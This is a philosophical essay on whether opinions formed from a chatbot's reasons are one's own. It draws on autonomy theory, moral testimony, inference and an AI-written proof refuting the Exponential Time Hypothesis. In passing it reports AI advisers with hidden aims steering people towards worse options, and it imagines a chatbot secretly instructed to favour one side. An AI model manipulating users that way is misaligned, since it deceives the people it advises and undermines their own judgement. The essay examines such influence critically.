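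Someone who approves an agent's suggestion with little scrutiny, as many of the analysts working with Claude did, has still read the plan before the agent carries it out. That should give them some feeling that they made the decision, though the agent has openly argued for the plan. Wegner and Wheatley's explanation of hypnosis suggests that this feeling could fade. They propose that people who follow one suggestion after another come to see the hypnotist as the cause of their actions, and their own thoughts as repeating the hypnotist's suggestions.

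Asking outright for an argument meets the conditions least well. Ana had only a question in mind, so the chatbot's five steps had little to match.

| Way of working | Did a thought come first? | Did it match the result? | Is the rival hidden? | Predicted felt authorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting autocomplete | Yes, though the AI may have prompted it | Closely | Almost | Strongest |
| Expanding one's own outline | Yes, for the main points | In part | No | Strong for the main points, weak for the rest |
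| Nodding through an agent's suggestion | Yes, after reading it | Yes, for the decision | No | Some for the decision, little for the reasons |
| Requesting an argument outright | Only the question | Hardly | No | Weakest |

The findings on AI users only partly fit this order. Most people in the autocomplete experiments did not notice that the slanted suggestions had changed their views, as we would expect if the suggestions felt like their own thoughts. People whose essays began with ChatGPT's version reported less ownership than those who wrote alone, which also fits. But in the experiment by Gero and colleagues, having an AI expand an outline reduced ownership more than the other two kinds of help. The participant who wrote that the ideas were theirs but the result was not may have felt the split in the table, which a single rating of the whole essay would not show.

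The analysts' responses are harder to explain. About half rated the final recommendation as more their own even though Claude had openly argued for its side, but this was also the decision Claude influenced least.

None of these experiments compared all four ways of working, and most measured ownership, influence or responsibility, not who participants thought had come up with the reasons. Researchers could test this directly by giving everyone the same sentence, either as grey text at the cursor or in a labelled chat window, varying how early it appeared, and asking who thought of it. The theory predicts that an early suggestion in a labelled window would feel least like the writer's own.

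### Where effort predicts something different

In 2012 Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely described the IKEA effect, named after the furniture chain, in which people value something more because they assembled it themselves, provided they finish the job. If the same is true of arguments, the ranking changes. Autocomplete should drop to near the bottom, because pressing a key takes hardly any effort. An argument that someone requests could rise to the top if they then spend a week analyzing it and putting it in their own words, as Ana did.

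Effort alone does not explain the results so far. In Gero and colleagues' study, participants who edited the AI's drafts changed more than those who edited their own, yet felt the least ownership, perhaps because correcting someone else's text does not feel like creating anything. However, a few people in Wei and colleagues' survey felt more ownership after bad output, perhaps because it left them more to do.

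The two predictions are also about different feelings. The IKEA effect concerns how much people value a thing, and people can love a bookcase they assembled without thinking they designed it. Ana's week of work should therefore strengthen her feeling of ownership more than her feeling of authorship.

At the meeting, however, the three conditions also hold for her. She thinks of the delay that each driver causes and mentions it a moment later, with no chatbot in the room. She should feel like the author of what she is saying, and she is. She would be mistaken only if she took that feeling as a sign that she had devised the argument.

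## Can a view be autonomous when a machine supplied the reasons?

Ana can feel like the author of what she says at the meeting and still wonder whether her support for the charge is really her own, which is a question about autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomous people as moved by considerations that belong to their authentic selves and that nobody has simply imposed on them. Someone can be autonomous in general but not in one respect, as some people think addicted smokers are. Nobody doubts that Ana runs her own life, so the dispute is only about her view of the charge.

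Most theories of autonomy were designed to apply to desires. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), John Christman conceded that his focus on desires had been narrow. In *Autonomous by default* (2012), Quante describes Christman's theory as covering beliefs too. Applying these theories to a political opinion therefore extends them only slightly.

### What the theories say about Ana

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants to resist the craving, so an addict who gives in acts on a desire they reject. For Frankfurt, a desire is fully a person's own when they wholeheartedly want it to move them. He later wrote that how they came to want this is irrelevant. By this standard, Ana's view is her own, whatever part the chatbot played, because she thought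 over the five steps and stands behind the conclusion.

But Ana's reflection may be no more independent than the view itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that manipulation or oppression can distort people's judgements about their desires as easily as the desires themselves. If every judgement then needs a higher one to validate it, the checking never ends. Ana has a mild form of this problem, because apart from what she already knew about her city, she had only what the chatbot gave her to reflect with that evening, including an idea of fairness.

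In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Gerald Dworkin (1981) therefore adds a second requirement, which he calls procedural independence. People must identify with the influences that motivate them, and the process of identifying must itself meet certain constraints. As quoted in Vice's *Personal Autonomy* (1999), no influence may make the process "in some way alien to the individual". Hypnosis fails this test, but a good education passes because it makes people better at reflecting. The chatbot's influence on Ana resembled both, since it taught her how a charge could reduce traffic but gave her no objection to think about. Vice argues that a person can meet both of Dworkin's requirements and still not be autonomous.

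Christman looks instead at how the person came to have the desire. Alfred Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions, which in plainer words are:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention to it.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains why they did not resist.
3. Their reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

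The first condition could give different results for different parts of Ana's argument. She might not have minded if she had noticed the chatbot choosing lost time as the main harm, but she might have objected on behalf of the night-shift cleaner if she had noticed it judging fairness by how poorer residents do as a group. Mele also found a gap in the third condition, which covers only the period when the desire was forming. Ana could have reflected sensibly that night and held the view ever since against all the evidence. Christman told him privately that he wanted people to be minimally rational in the present as well.

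Mele's own theory, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), relies on an example about two philosophers. One has become devoted to her work through years of her own choices. At the dean's request, brainwashers implant exactly the same values in her easygoing colleague Beth overnight. Beth endorses her new values as sincerely as her colleague does, so the two are equally autonomous on Frankfurt's theory. Mele says that Beth's values are not autonomous, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to control her own mental life. Ana's view changed only because she read the chatbot's reasons and found them good, so the chatbot did not bypass her control in this way. Slanted autocomplete is a harder case, because most people who used it never noticed their opinions changing.

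John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza wrote about moral responsibility, but their idea also suits theorists who equate autonomy with the ability to respond to reasons. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they say that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it was their own and was sensitive to reasons. Roughly, the process must enable the person to recognise a sensible range of reasons for doing otherwise, and must sometimes lead the person to act on them. So it matters how Ana would have responded to a bad argument. Suppose the chatbot had said that a charge would reduce traffic because it would make the city richer. If she would have accepted that too, her opinions came from the chatbot's fluent prose and had little to do with the quality of its reasons. This is a real possibility, since many of Shaw and Nave's participants accepted wrong answers that they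 could have caught by doing one addition. Taylor (2010) argues against both this theory and Frankfurt's in *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes*.

Relational theories concern a person's dealings with other people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers of autonomy now see no necessary conflict between social ties and deciding for oneself, but relational theorists disagree about which ties matter. Andrea Westlund thinks autonomous people must be disposed to answer for their commitments when others challenge them. By this standard, Ana does well if she takes the shopkeeper's question seriously. Marina Oshana thinks people lack autonomy when others have too much power over them, even if they agreed to the arrangement. She would ask how much of Ana's information one company controls. Critics reply that this theory denies autonomy to people who freely and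 sensibly choose to live under authority, as a monk might.

To see the differences more clearly, suppose the company that runs the chatbot had secretly instructed it to favour such charges, and it had still produced the same five steps.

| Theory | Is the view Ana's own? | With the secret instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Yes | Yes |
| Dworkin | Probably | Probably not, if the instruction corrupts her reflection |
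| Christman | Yes, with doubts about the judgement calls | No, if she would have resisted had she known |
| Mele | Yes | Probably, since she still weighed the reasons |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Yes, if she would have rejected a bad argument | The same |
| Westlund | Yes, if she is ready to answer for it | The same |
| Oshana | Depends on the company's power over her | Less likely |

Ana reads the same words in both versions and has the same thoughts about them. Her view can be her own in one version but not the other only if something she could not have seen on the screen affects whether it is her own. Hidden instructions plausibly do, because people reasonably care who is trying to influence them and why.

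### Had the chatbot argued the other side

A sceptic doesn't need a secret instruction to deny that the view is Ana's. The argument can run like this:

1. If the chatbot had argued against the charge, Ana would now oppose it as firmly as she supports it.
2. Which side the chatbot took had no bearing on whether the charge is a good idea.
3. So something with no bearing on the truth explains why she supports the charge instead of opposing it.
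4. A view is a person's own only if their own judgement explains why they hold it and not its opposite.
5. So Ana's support for the charge is not her own.

The first step is believable because a coin flip changed most of the analysts' decisions in the trial. The coin also made the second step true there, but that step is less secure outside the trial, where a chatbot may favour one side for good reasons, such as the weight of the research it learned from.

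Facts about what would have happened do not by themselves settle whether a decision or view is someone's own. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, a teaching page, describes one of Frankfurt's cases, in which a hidden device would have made Jones vote a certain way if he had been about to do anything else. Jones votes that way unprompted, so the device never acts. The vote is his even though he could not have done otherwise. Fischer drew the same lesson in an earlier article, also called *Responsibility and Control*, stressing that such standby factors play no role in the actual decision. But unlike the device, the chatbot did act, giving Ana her reasons, so the sceptic can still point to what actually happened.

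But much the same is true of views nobody thinks of as borrowed. In the lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen imagines identical twins separated at birth, one raised Presbyterian and the other Catholic. When they meet, each realises that she would almost certainly hold her sister's faith if they had swapped homes. Cohen, who grew up in a communist family in Montreal, admits that a twin with milder politics would shake his confidence in his own egalitarianism, even if the twin had no new argument.

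Scholarly opinions are open to the same doubt. In 1961 Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting. At Oxford he learned to distinguish analytic truths, which are true by meaning alone ("All bachelors are unmarried"), from synthetic ones, which are not. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. Quine, rejected the distinction. Cohen studied Quine's arguments closely, read articles on both sides and decided that Quine was wrong. Yet he noticed that most people of his generation who had studied at Harvard agreed with Quine, and he could not believe this was an accident.

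Cohen uses such cases to argue that it is irrational to believe one thing over a rival when you know you lack good reason to. He holds that you lack good reason if you cannot justifiably think your grounds are better than those of people who believe the rival. Many people can see that this is true of beliefs they owe to their upbringing, so he concludes that they are irrational to hold those beliefs. Cohen was not sure the argument was sound, and Boot calls it fallacious in an essay also titled *Paradoxes of Conviction*.

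Even if Cohen's argument is sound, it shows that such beliefs are irrational, not that they belong to someone else. Cohen assumes that the believer has reflected on the belief and kept it. His own egalitarianism was surely his, though it may have been unjustified. The sceptic's fourth step implies that it was not his, and that most people's religion and politics are not theirs either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy, which any plausible account must grant to most adults, from an ideal that perhaps nobody reaches. The fourth step makes sense only as a requirement of that ideal.

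Cohen's argument still threatens Ana's confidence, because she has not heard the case against the charge at all. The threat depends on how good the other side's reasons are, not on how easily her view could have been different. The blog post *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008) also makes this point about Cohen's Oxford example. Someone raised to believe that the earth is flat would probably believe it, but this need not worry anyone who believes it is round, because the evidence is overwhelming. To people who say they know a deeper case for their own side, Cohen answers that they probably do, but that they have no reason to think their opponents don't know an equally deep case for theirs.

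Roger White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, distinguishes causes of a belief that also support it from causes that don't. His memory that a friend's baby is called Owen both explains and supports his belief that the baby is a boy. Similarly, "each car slows everyone else down" may be both why Ana supports the charge and a reason to support it, whereas "the chatbot took that side" is only a cause. White doubts that learning about causes of the second kind has any special power to undermine a belief. He suggests that when it should trouble us, this is often because it reveals something else, such as an unreliable method or disagreement with people equally well placed to judge.

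For Ana, it shows that someone else selected her evidence. Suppose she starts out at 50 percent, and the chatbot succeeds in convincing her 90 percent of the time when it argues for the better side and 80 percent when it argues for the worse. If a coin flip determines the side, a convincing case for the charge should raise her confidence only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 percent. If the chatbot instead takes the better side four times out of five, the same text should raise her confidence to (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8), or about 82 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why the origin of an argument can matter to someone who has found no flaw in it.

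Learning about the coin should therefore make Ana less sure, but it need not make the view any less hers. A slight leaning towards the charge can be as much her own opinion as certainty. It would be more worrying if she stayed just as certain, because by Fischer and Ravizza's standard that would suggest her view had stopped responding to reasons.

Judgement calls complicate this, because there may be no fact about which option is right. The political philosopher Brian Barry gave Cohen the example of two people who see the same play and agree on its strengths and faults, but weigh them differently and so disagree about how good it is. Barry saw nothing irrational in that. Cohen replied that it is peculiar for them to keep their views once they attribute the disagreement entirely to their different backgrounds. Barry's position seems stronger when the question is what a city should care about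 most. Ana can put lost time ahead of air pollution without claiming that everyone else is mistaken. But she has to actually hold that priority, and she may never have considered the alternative.

### Is an AI adviser different from a teacher?

In some ways, a chatbot threatens autonomy less than an upbringing does. Parents and teachers help to form the standards by which people later judge arguments, so people may have no independent way to check their influence. Ana was already an adult with values she had formed elsewhere when she used the chatbot. She also had no relationship to protect by agreeing with it, whereas Cohen thought that personal ties had made his teachers' reasons more persuasive. And she could have asked the same chatbot for the case against the charge, which would have been easier than it was for an Oxford student in 1961 to hear the best arguments from Harvard.

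Other differences between chatbots and teachers are less reassuring. Students learn a teacher's leanings over the years and can allow for them, but a chatbot's leanings are harder to learn, and a company can change them overnight. A teacher also usually believes what they teach and can be challenged on it later, while a chatbot may argue just as well for the opposite view in the next conversation.

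The number of people who get their reasons from the same machine may matter most. Oxford and Harvard taught different things, so Cohen could hardly avoid noticing that his view depended on where he had studied. When nobody assigned Claude a side in the analysts' task, it nearly always made the same choices. If most of a city asks the same chatbot about the charge and gets the same argument, Ana will meet few people who were convinced of the opposite. Cohen thought an imaginary twin should trouble people as much as a real one, but in practice people who never encounter disagreement have less reason to imagine it.

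### Why thinking for oneself does not mean thinking alone

Epistemic autonomy is self-government in what one believes. An old ideal of it is to believe only what one can establish without relying on anyone else. Linda Zagzebski argues against this ideal in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). People cannot check whether their own senses, memory and reasoning are reliable without using them, so everyone has to begin by trusting these faculties. They trust them because the faculties seem to lead to the truth when used with care, and other people have the same faculties. Trusting only one's own is therefore inconsistent. Zagzebski concludes that one can reasonably adopt another person's belief instead of working the matter out, if one conscientiously judges that doing so is more likely to lead to the truth.

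Her argument does not transfer neatly to chatbots, because it depends on other people being like oneself, and how far a language model is like a person is disputed. Trust in a chatbot would have to rest more on its record. That works for questions with checkable answers, but nobody can score a chatbot's answers on whether cities should give more weight to time than to clean air.

Jonathan Matheson, in *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* (2021), replaces self-reliance with good judgement about when to rely on one's own thinking and when to rely on other people's. J. Adam Carter, in *Autonomous Knowledge* (2022), focuses more on how beliefs arise. Carter builds on Mele and argues that knowledge itself requires autonomous belief. If a brain implant installed true beliefs in someone overnight, those beliefs would not be knowledge, because the implant would have bypassed the person's own abilities.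 Ana passes Carter's test because she used her own judgement to assess the five steps. It is less clear that she passes Matheson's, because she relied, probably without deciding to, on the chatbot's selection of which considerations deserved a mention.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that a language model can reliably pass on information but has no reflective justification for it, meaning no grasp of why it is true. Hila predicts that people who settle for reliable answers will lose the habit of asking for reasons, and that society will produce less real knowledge. Hila says people should assess the source when they cannot assess a claim directly, and that their duty to assess both claims and sources is strongest in their own fields. This duty is therefore stronger for the analysts, who were choosing methods in their own profession, than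 for Ana. However, Hila offers no measurements to support the prediction, and it fits bare answers better than Ana's case, because the chatbot gave her reasons.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google take a more hopeful view in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026). They accept that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on experts. They describe epistemic agency, in its narrow sense, as reflecting on and questioning one's own beliefs to understand or justify them better. They think AI could support this, but warn of lost skills and persuasive manipulation. Their remedies include AI systems whose claims people can test, technical records of where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. Such records would help Ana remember what the chatbot supplied, but she could not use them to find out what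 it had left out.

### Persuasion, manipulation and the one-sided case

Several of these theories treat manipulation as a threat to autonomy and persuasion as compatible with it, so it matters which of the two Ana experienced. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum distinguish them in *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (2019). Persuasion gives people reasons they can weigh for themselves, while manipulation covertly influences their decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Coercion takes away people's acceptable options, and people generally know when it is happening to them.

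An honest but one-sided case has features of both persuasion and manipulation. The listener can inspect everything in it and is free to reject it, but cannot weigh a reason that nobody mentions. This is no problem in court, because everyone knows that a barrister argues for one side and that another barrister will argue for the other. A financial adviser who did the same while posing as impartial would be manipulating clients, even if every sentence were true, by relying on them to take silence about a product's drawbacks as a sign that it had none.

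Ana asked whether the city should introduce the charge, the kind of question people put to an impartial adviser, but the chatbot argued for one side, as a barrister would. If the one-sidedness was only an unintended habit left over from training, the answer was poor advice but not manipulation in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's sense, which requires intention. If the chatbot had been following the secret instruction, the company would have been manipulating her, even though she would have read exactly the same text.

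The analysts' trial falls somewhere between persuasion and manipulation. Claude argued openly and honestly, which is persuasion, but the researchers hid why it took the side it did. They did this to measure its influence and had no stake in which option the analysts chose. A company that secretly assigned its chatbot a side to sell something would not have that excuse. The advisers in the study by Sabour, Liu and their colleagues are a much clearer case of manipulation, because they had a hidden aim of steering people towards worse options.

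Telling people about a hidden influence may not be enough to remedy it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's emphasis on hidden influence suggests this easy remedy, but warnings did not help in the autocomplete experiments. An influence that people know about but cannot correct for may no longer count as manipulation, yet it can still leave them with opinions that their own judgement did not produce.

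## Can reasoning be taken over from someone else, or only its conclusion?

When Ana read the chatbot's five steps, she could have come to support the charge because she thought chatbots are usually right about such things and took the conclusion on trust. Or she could have come to support it because drivers do not pay for the delay they cause, and a charge would make them pay. Either way she would hold the same opinion and could recite the same five steps at the meeting, but the steps would be her reasons only in the second case.

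Real cases are usually mixed. Ana cannot check from home that poorer residents use buses most, so she has to take the chatbot's word for it, as she might take a newspaper's. She can still work out for herself what follows from it. Everyone takes some premises on trust, but it is less clear whether anyone can take over the reasoning from those premises in the same way.

### Carroll's tortoise

In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, Boghossian (2019) distinguishes an argument, a set of propositions made up of premises and a conclusion, from reasoning, a person's move from some beliefs to another. A chatbot can put an argument on Ana's screen without her doing any reasoning.

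Lewis Carroll's short dialogue *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895) shows how wide this gap is. A tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He does not yet accept the conclusion, that the two sides are equal to each other, and challenges Achilles to make him accept it. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise grants it but still does not accept the conclusion, so Achilles asks him to grant that if all three premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Months later they are still adding premises, with a thousand and one steps written in the notebook.

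Achilles can only give the tortoise more sentences to agree with, and the tortoise already agrees with them without drawing the conclusion. He could even accept the conclusion, perhaps because he trusts Euclid, without having inferred it from anything. Similarly, it wouldn't help Ana if the chatbot added a line saying that steps 1 to 4 support step 5. The philosopher Peter Winch concluded from the story that learning to infer "is learning to do something", as quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*.

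Boghossian's "Taking Condition" tries to say what that something involves. A person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw the conclusion because of this. Hlobil's *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference* puts this condition at the centre of the recent debate. Ana meets it if she supports the charge because she takes the unpaid delay to count in its favour, but not if she found the first four lines sensible and accepted the fifth because it came from the same source.

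The main objection to the condition is that it leads back to Carroll's regress. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, consider a detective who concludes from fingerprints on a weapon that the butler did it. Under the condition, the detective must take it that the fingerprints support this conclusion. If this "taking" is a belief, the detective needs a good reason for it, and would normally infer it from something more general, such as that people leave fingerprints on weapons they use. But that inference needs its own taking, and so on. McHugh and Way add that children and animals seem to reason without having any concept of support. Boghossian himself noticed that when an adult concludes from last night's rain that the streets are wet, the conclusion seems to come immediately, without a separate thought about whether the rain supports it.

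In *Inferential transitions*, Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum propose that basic inferences follow rules built into the way the mind works, and that following such a rule is already an implicit kind of taking. This would avoid the regress, because a built-in rule is not a further belief. Explicit taking also requires a disposition to endorse the inference. But implicit taking requires so little that a person could do it without noticing, which makes it hard to tell from outside whether Ana has done it.

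Both sides of this dispute agree that inferring is something a person does, and one of McHugh and Way's examples suggests how to tell whether Ana has done it. It would be very odd to conclude from a horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that horoscopes are no evidence about tests. But there is nothing odd about saying, "I can't see how these reasons support the charge, but the chatbot is usually right." If Ana could comfortably say that, she took the conclusion on trust.

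People can also take over the reasoning without accepting its conclusion. Wright (2012) points out that we can infer from a supposition, or from something we think is false, perhaps to show that it is false. An opponent of the charge who doubts that the city would spend the money on buses can still follow the chatbot's argument by supposing that it would. He may do more of the chatbot's reasoning himself than a supporter who trusts it.

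### Reasons that arrive after the belief

Basing is the relation between a belief and the reasons for which a person actually holds it. Suppose Ana had wanted the charge for years because traffic wakes her at six, and had asked the chatbot for the best case for the charge. She might have received much the same five steps and found them just as convincing. But her belief would still be based on her lost sleep, and the five steps would be a rationalisation, meaning reasons she gives for her view that are not why she holds it. She need not be lying, and the chatbot's reasons could be better than hers.

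Some of the analysts who worked with Claude may have done this. When an analyst stated a preference before Claude agreed with it, Claude's arguments cannot have produced the preference, although they may have strengthened it. An analyst who later gave only those arguments as the reason for the choice left out whatever had settled it.

We can try to tell the cases apart by refuting a premise. Suppose a survey found that roadworks cause nearly all the delay in Ana's city. If she had relied on the chatbot's argument, she should become less sure about the charge. The light sleeper would want another argument, which a chatbot could give her in seconds. If she replaced every refuted reason with a new one and never became less sure, her belief probably did not depend on any of them.

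The results can mislead, though. A belief with two independent supports can survive losing one, and beliefs can also outlast the reasons that produced them. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard had students try to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, gave them made-up scores, and then admitted this. Students given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than students given low scores did. A drop in confidence also does not prove that Ana had reasoned from the premise, because someone who simply trusted the chatbot would become less sure on learning that it had got something wrong.

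The shopkeeper's question about Sunday mornings is a better test for that last case. If delay is her reason, she should not want the charge then. The light sleeper would want it then most of all, and someone who had taken the conclusion on trust would have to go back and ask. The test wrongly fails people who hold a view for a reason but miss one of its implications. It also wrongly passes people, such as barristers, who can work out the implications of arguments they don't believe.

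Philosophers disagree about what such tests measure because they disagree about whether a belief can rest on a reason that neither causes nor sustains it. Keith Lehrer (1971) imagined a lawyer who believes his client is innocent of one murder because of a tarot reading. He then discovers a complicated but sound line of evidence that proves it. He sees that it is conclusive, but the crime is so horrible that without the tarot reading he could not bring himself to believe in the man's innocence. Lehrer thought the lawyer knows his client is innocent because of the evidence, even though the tarot reading sustains the belief. Critics reply that the lawyer has an excellent reason for his belief but does not hold it for that reason. If Lehrer is right, the light sleeper could know that the charge is a good idea because of the chatbot's argument, even if she would never have accepted it after a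 good night's sleep.

The basis of a belief can also change. McHugh and Way find it plausible that basing one belief on another involves being disposed to reason from the second to the first, so that the person would reaffirm the first on those grounds if the question came up. Suppose the light sleeper moves to a quiet village, forgets about the noise, and still supports the charge because of the delay. Her reason for supporting it is now the delay, which she first used as a rationalisation.

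### What understanding why requires

Ana could infer the conclusion from the chatbot's reasons and still have a poor grasp of why they support it. Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), and *Understanding Why* (2016), treats understanding why something is so as a set of abilities. Someone who has them can handle the reasons, and not only report them. Hills also requires the explanation to be correct, so Ana can understand why the city should introduce the charge only if it really should, and for these reasons. Assuming that it should, Ana's record looks like this:

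| Hills's ability | Does Ana have it? |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Probably: she read it twice and thought it over |
| Explain it in her own words | Yes, at the meeting |
| Draw the conclusion from the reasons | Not shown: the chatbot printed the conclusion underneath them |
| Draw a similar conclusion from similar reasons | Not shown until she answers the shopkeeper about Sunday mornings |
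| Give the right reasons when told the conclusion | Yes, though she may be reciting them |
| Give the right reasons for a similar conclusion | Not shown: someone could ask why an airport should charge airlines more to land at busy hours |

The airport question is a good test because it involves no cars, buses or poorer residents, so remembering the chatbot's text is little help in answering it. Someone who understands the text will see that each plane landing at a busy hour delays the others, and that its airline does not pay for those delays.

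Even careful checking may not produce these abilities. In the blog post *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls that his adviser, Michael Sipser, gave him a handwritten proof to read in 1985. Fortnow spent many hours on it, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He had presumably seen how each line followed from earlier ones, which is about as much as the Taking Condition requires. He says he only really understood the result years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

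Hills thinks people can know why something is so without understanding it, because they can learn the reason from someone else and still be unable to use it. Paulina Sliwa disagrees, arguing that understanding why is the same as knowing why. If she is right, a good enough explanation might pass on understanding in full. Carroll's dialogue favours Hills, because Ana could accept on trust any further fact about how the reasons support the conclusion, including how to apply them to a new case, without being able to use it.

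### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Most people are comfortable taking a plumber's word about their boiler without understanding the reasons. Many are less comfortable doing the same in ethics. In one of Hills's examples, Eleanor has always eaten meat and has begun to realise that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. It would not seem odd for her to take her friend's word about how farms treat animals. Sarah McGrath, in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), asks why it seems odd to defer on the moral question when one already has the relevant facts. If there are moral truths, some people should be better at finding them, and deferring to those people should be as sensible as deferring to a plumber about a boiler.

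One possible explanation is that moral experts are hard to identify. We can check advice about a boiler by seeing whether the boiler works, but we can't check a moral adviser's record without relying on our own moral judgements. Hills gives a different explanation, which applies even when the friend is reliable and Eleanor comes to know that eating meat is wrong. Hills thinks that acting well includes doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and Eleanor does not grasp those reasons. She also could not justify herself to anyone who asked.

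In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014), Robert Howell imagines an app, much like a chatbot, that answers moral questions correctly, and asks what would be wrong with using it. His answer concerns character. A kind person's beliefs about cruelty are connected to what they notice, what they feel and what else they believe. Someone who looks up the answer gets a belief without these connections, so they may stop eating meat but still feel nothing when they see a dog being kicked.

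Defenders of moral deference reply that the examples make it look worse than it is. *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) points out that people often ask friends for moral advice, and that this is sensible when they are too angry or too involved to judge fairly. *A Defense of Moral Deference* (David Enoch, 2014) argues that when an adviser is more likely to be right, someone who insists on working it out alone puts others at greater risk of being wronged. A person can also defer now and come to understand later. Hills's and Howell's arguments give Eleanor good reason to keep thinking after she has changed her diet, but a weaker reason to keep eating meat until she has finished.

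The chatbot assessed fairness by considering poorer residents as a group, and that choice of standard is a moral judgement. If Ana accepted the standard because the chatbot used it, she deferred on a moral question without noticing the question. Enoch's defence of moral deference does not help her much, because it depends on having grounds to think that the adviser is more likely to be right. But unlike Howell's app, which only gives answers, the chatbot gave her reasons and would have given her more. If she had noticed the standard, she could have asked the chatbot to justify it and then judged the justification.

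### Relying on reasoning one has not redone

Tyler Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) begins with someone working through a long proof. By the last line, they are relying on memory for the early ones, without rechecking them or adding a premise about how reliable their memory is. Memory keeps the earlier results available, and the person is entitled to use them. Burge thinks relying on other people is similar: a person is entitled to accept a claim that they understand and that someone presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. They do not need to be able to explain why they are entitled to accept it.

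In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Burge applied similar ideas to mathematical results from computers. He starts from the idea that an intelligible message is normally a sign of a rational source, and that a rational source is normally a guide to truth. A chatbot's messages are intelligible, but the step from intelligible to true is less secure because companies train chatbots partly to write what people like, and the same chatbot can argue for either side. Burge's exception for cases where someone has stronger reasons not to believe a message also matters more here. It would matter, for example, to someone who learned that a coin toss had decided which side the AI argued.

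Burge's and Hills's views are compatible, because someone can be entitled to believe something without being able to explain it. On a purely factual matter, Ana could be entitled to believe the chatbot's conclusion and still be unable to explain it to the shopkeeper.

### How experts took over a machine's proof

Computer scientists have recently had to decide when to rely on a machine's reasoning and when to redo it, in a case concerning a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule gives a position for each of three switches, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its given position. The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. With *n* switches there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> settings, so adding one switch doubles the number. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the number of steps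 needed to solve the puzzle also grows exponentially. More exactly, their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that there is some number *c* above zero such that every method needs about 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof that the hypothesis is false. The number of steps its method takes is 2 to the power of roughly *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*). As *n* grows, log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below any positive *c*. OpenAI also provided a version with a slightly weaker bound, which the program Lean had checked.

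So there was excellent reason to believe the result before more than a handful of people understood it. Impagliazzo found the first version OpenAI sent "completely unreadable", according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026). Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced a clearer version before the release, and they plan a fully human-readable one. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding.

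Many experts accepted the result on trust at first. Two days after the release, Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". Henry Yuen responded similarly to an AI proof of a theorem he had left open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes that the proof is correct, partly because of a reported Lean version, but expects to need some time to digest it. Burge would call both entitled to their beliefs, though neither claimed to understand the proofs yet.

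By the time Fortnow wrote, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, giving up the best possible bound to make the idea easier to follow. Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. To simplify a proof, one has to know which parts are essential to the argument and which only improve the bound, and no one can learn that from Lean's approval. The simpler proofs are therefore good evidence of the understanding that Fortnow lacked in 1985, when he could vouch for every line of a proof but not say what made it work.

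In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculated how large a puzzle must be before the new method does anything cleverer than try every setting, a figure the original paper did not give. For the version that achieves the best bound, the puzzle needs at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses (switches and rules), while the observable universe contains only about 2<sup>266</sup> atoms. The method therefore refutes the hypothesis but will never speed up a real computer. Szeider worked this out from the original paper's settings while declining to judge whether its proof was correct. He was drawing consequences from an argument without first accepting it, as Wright describes.

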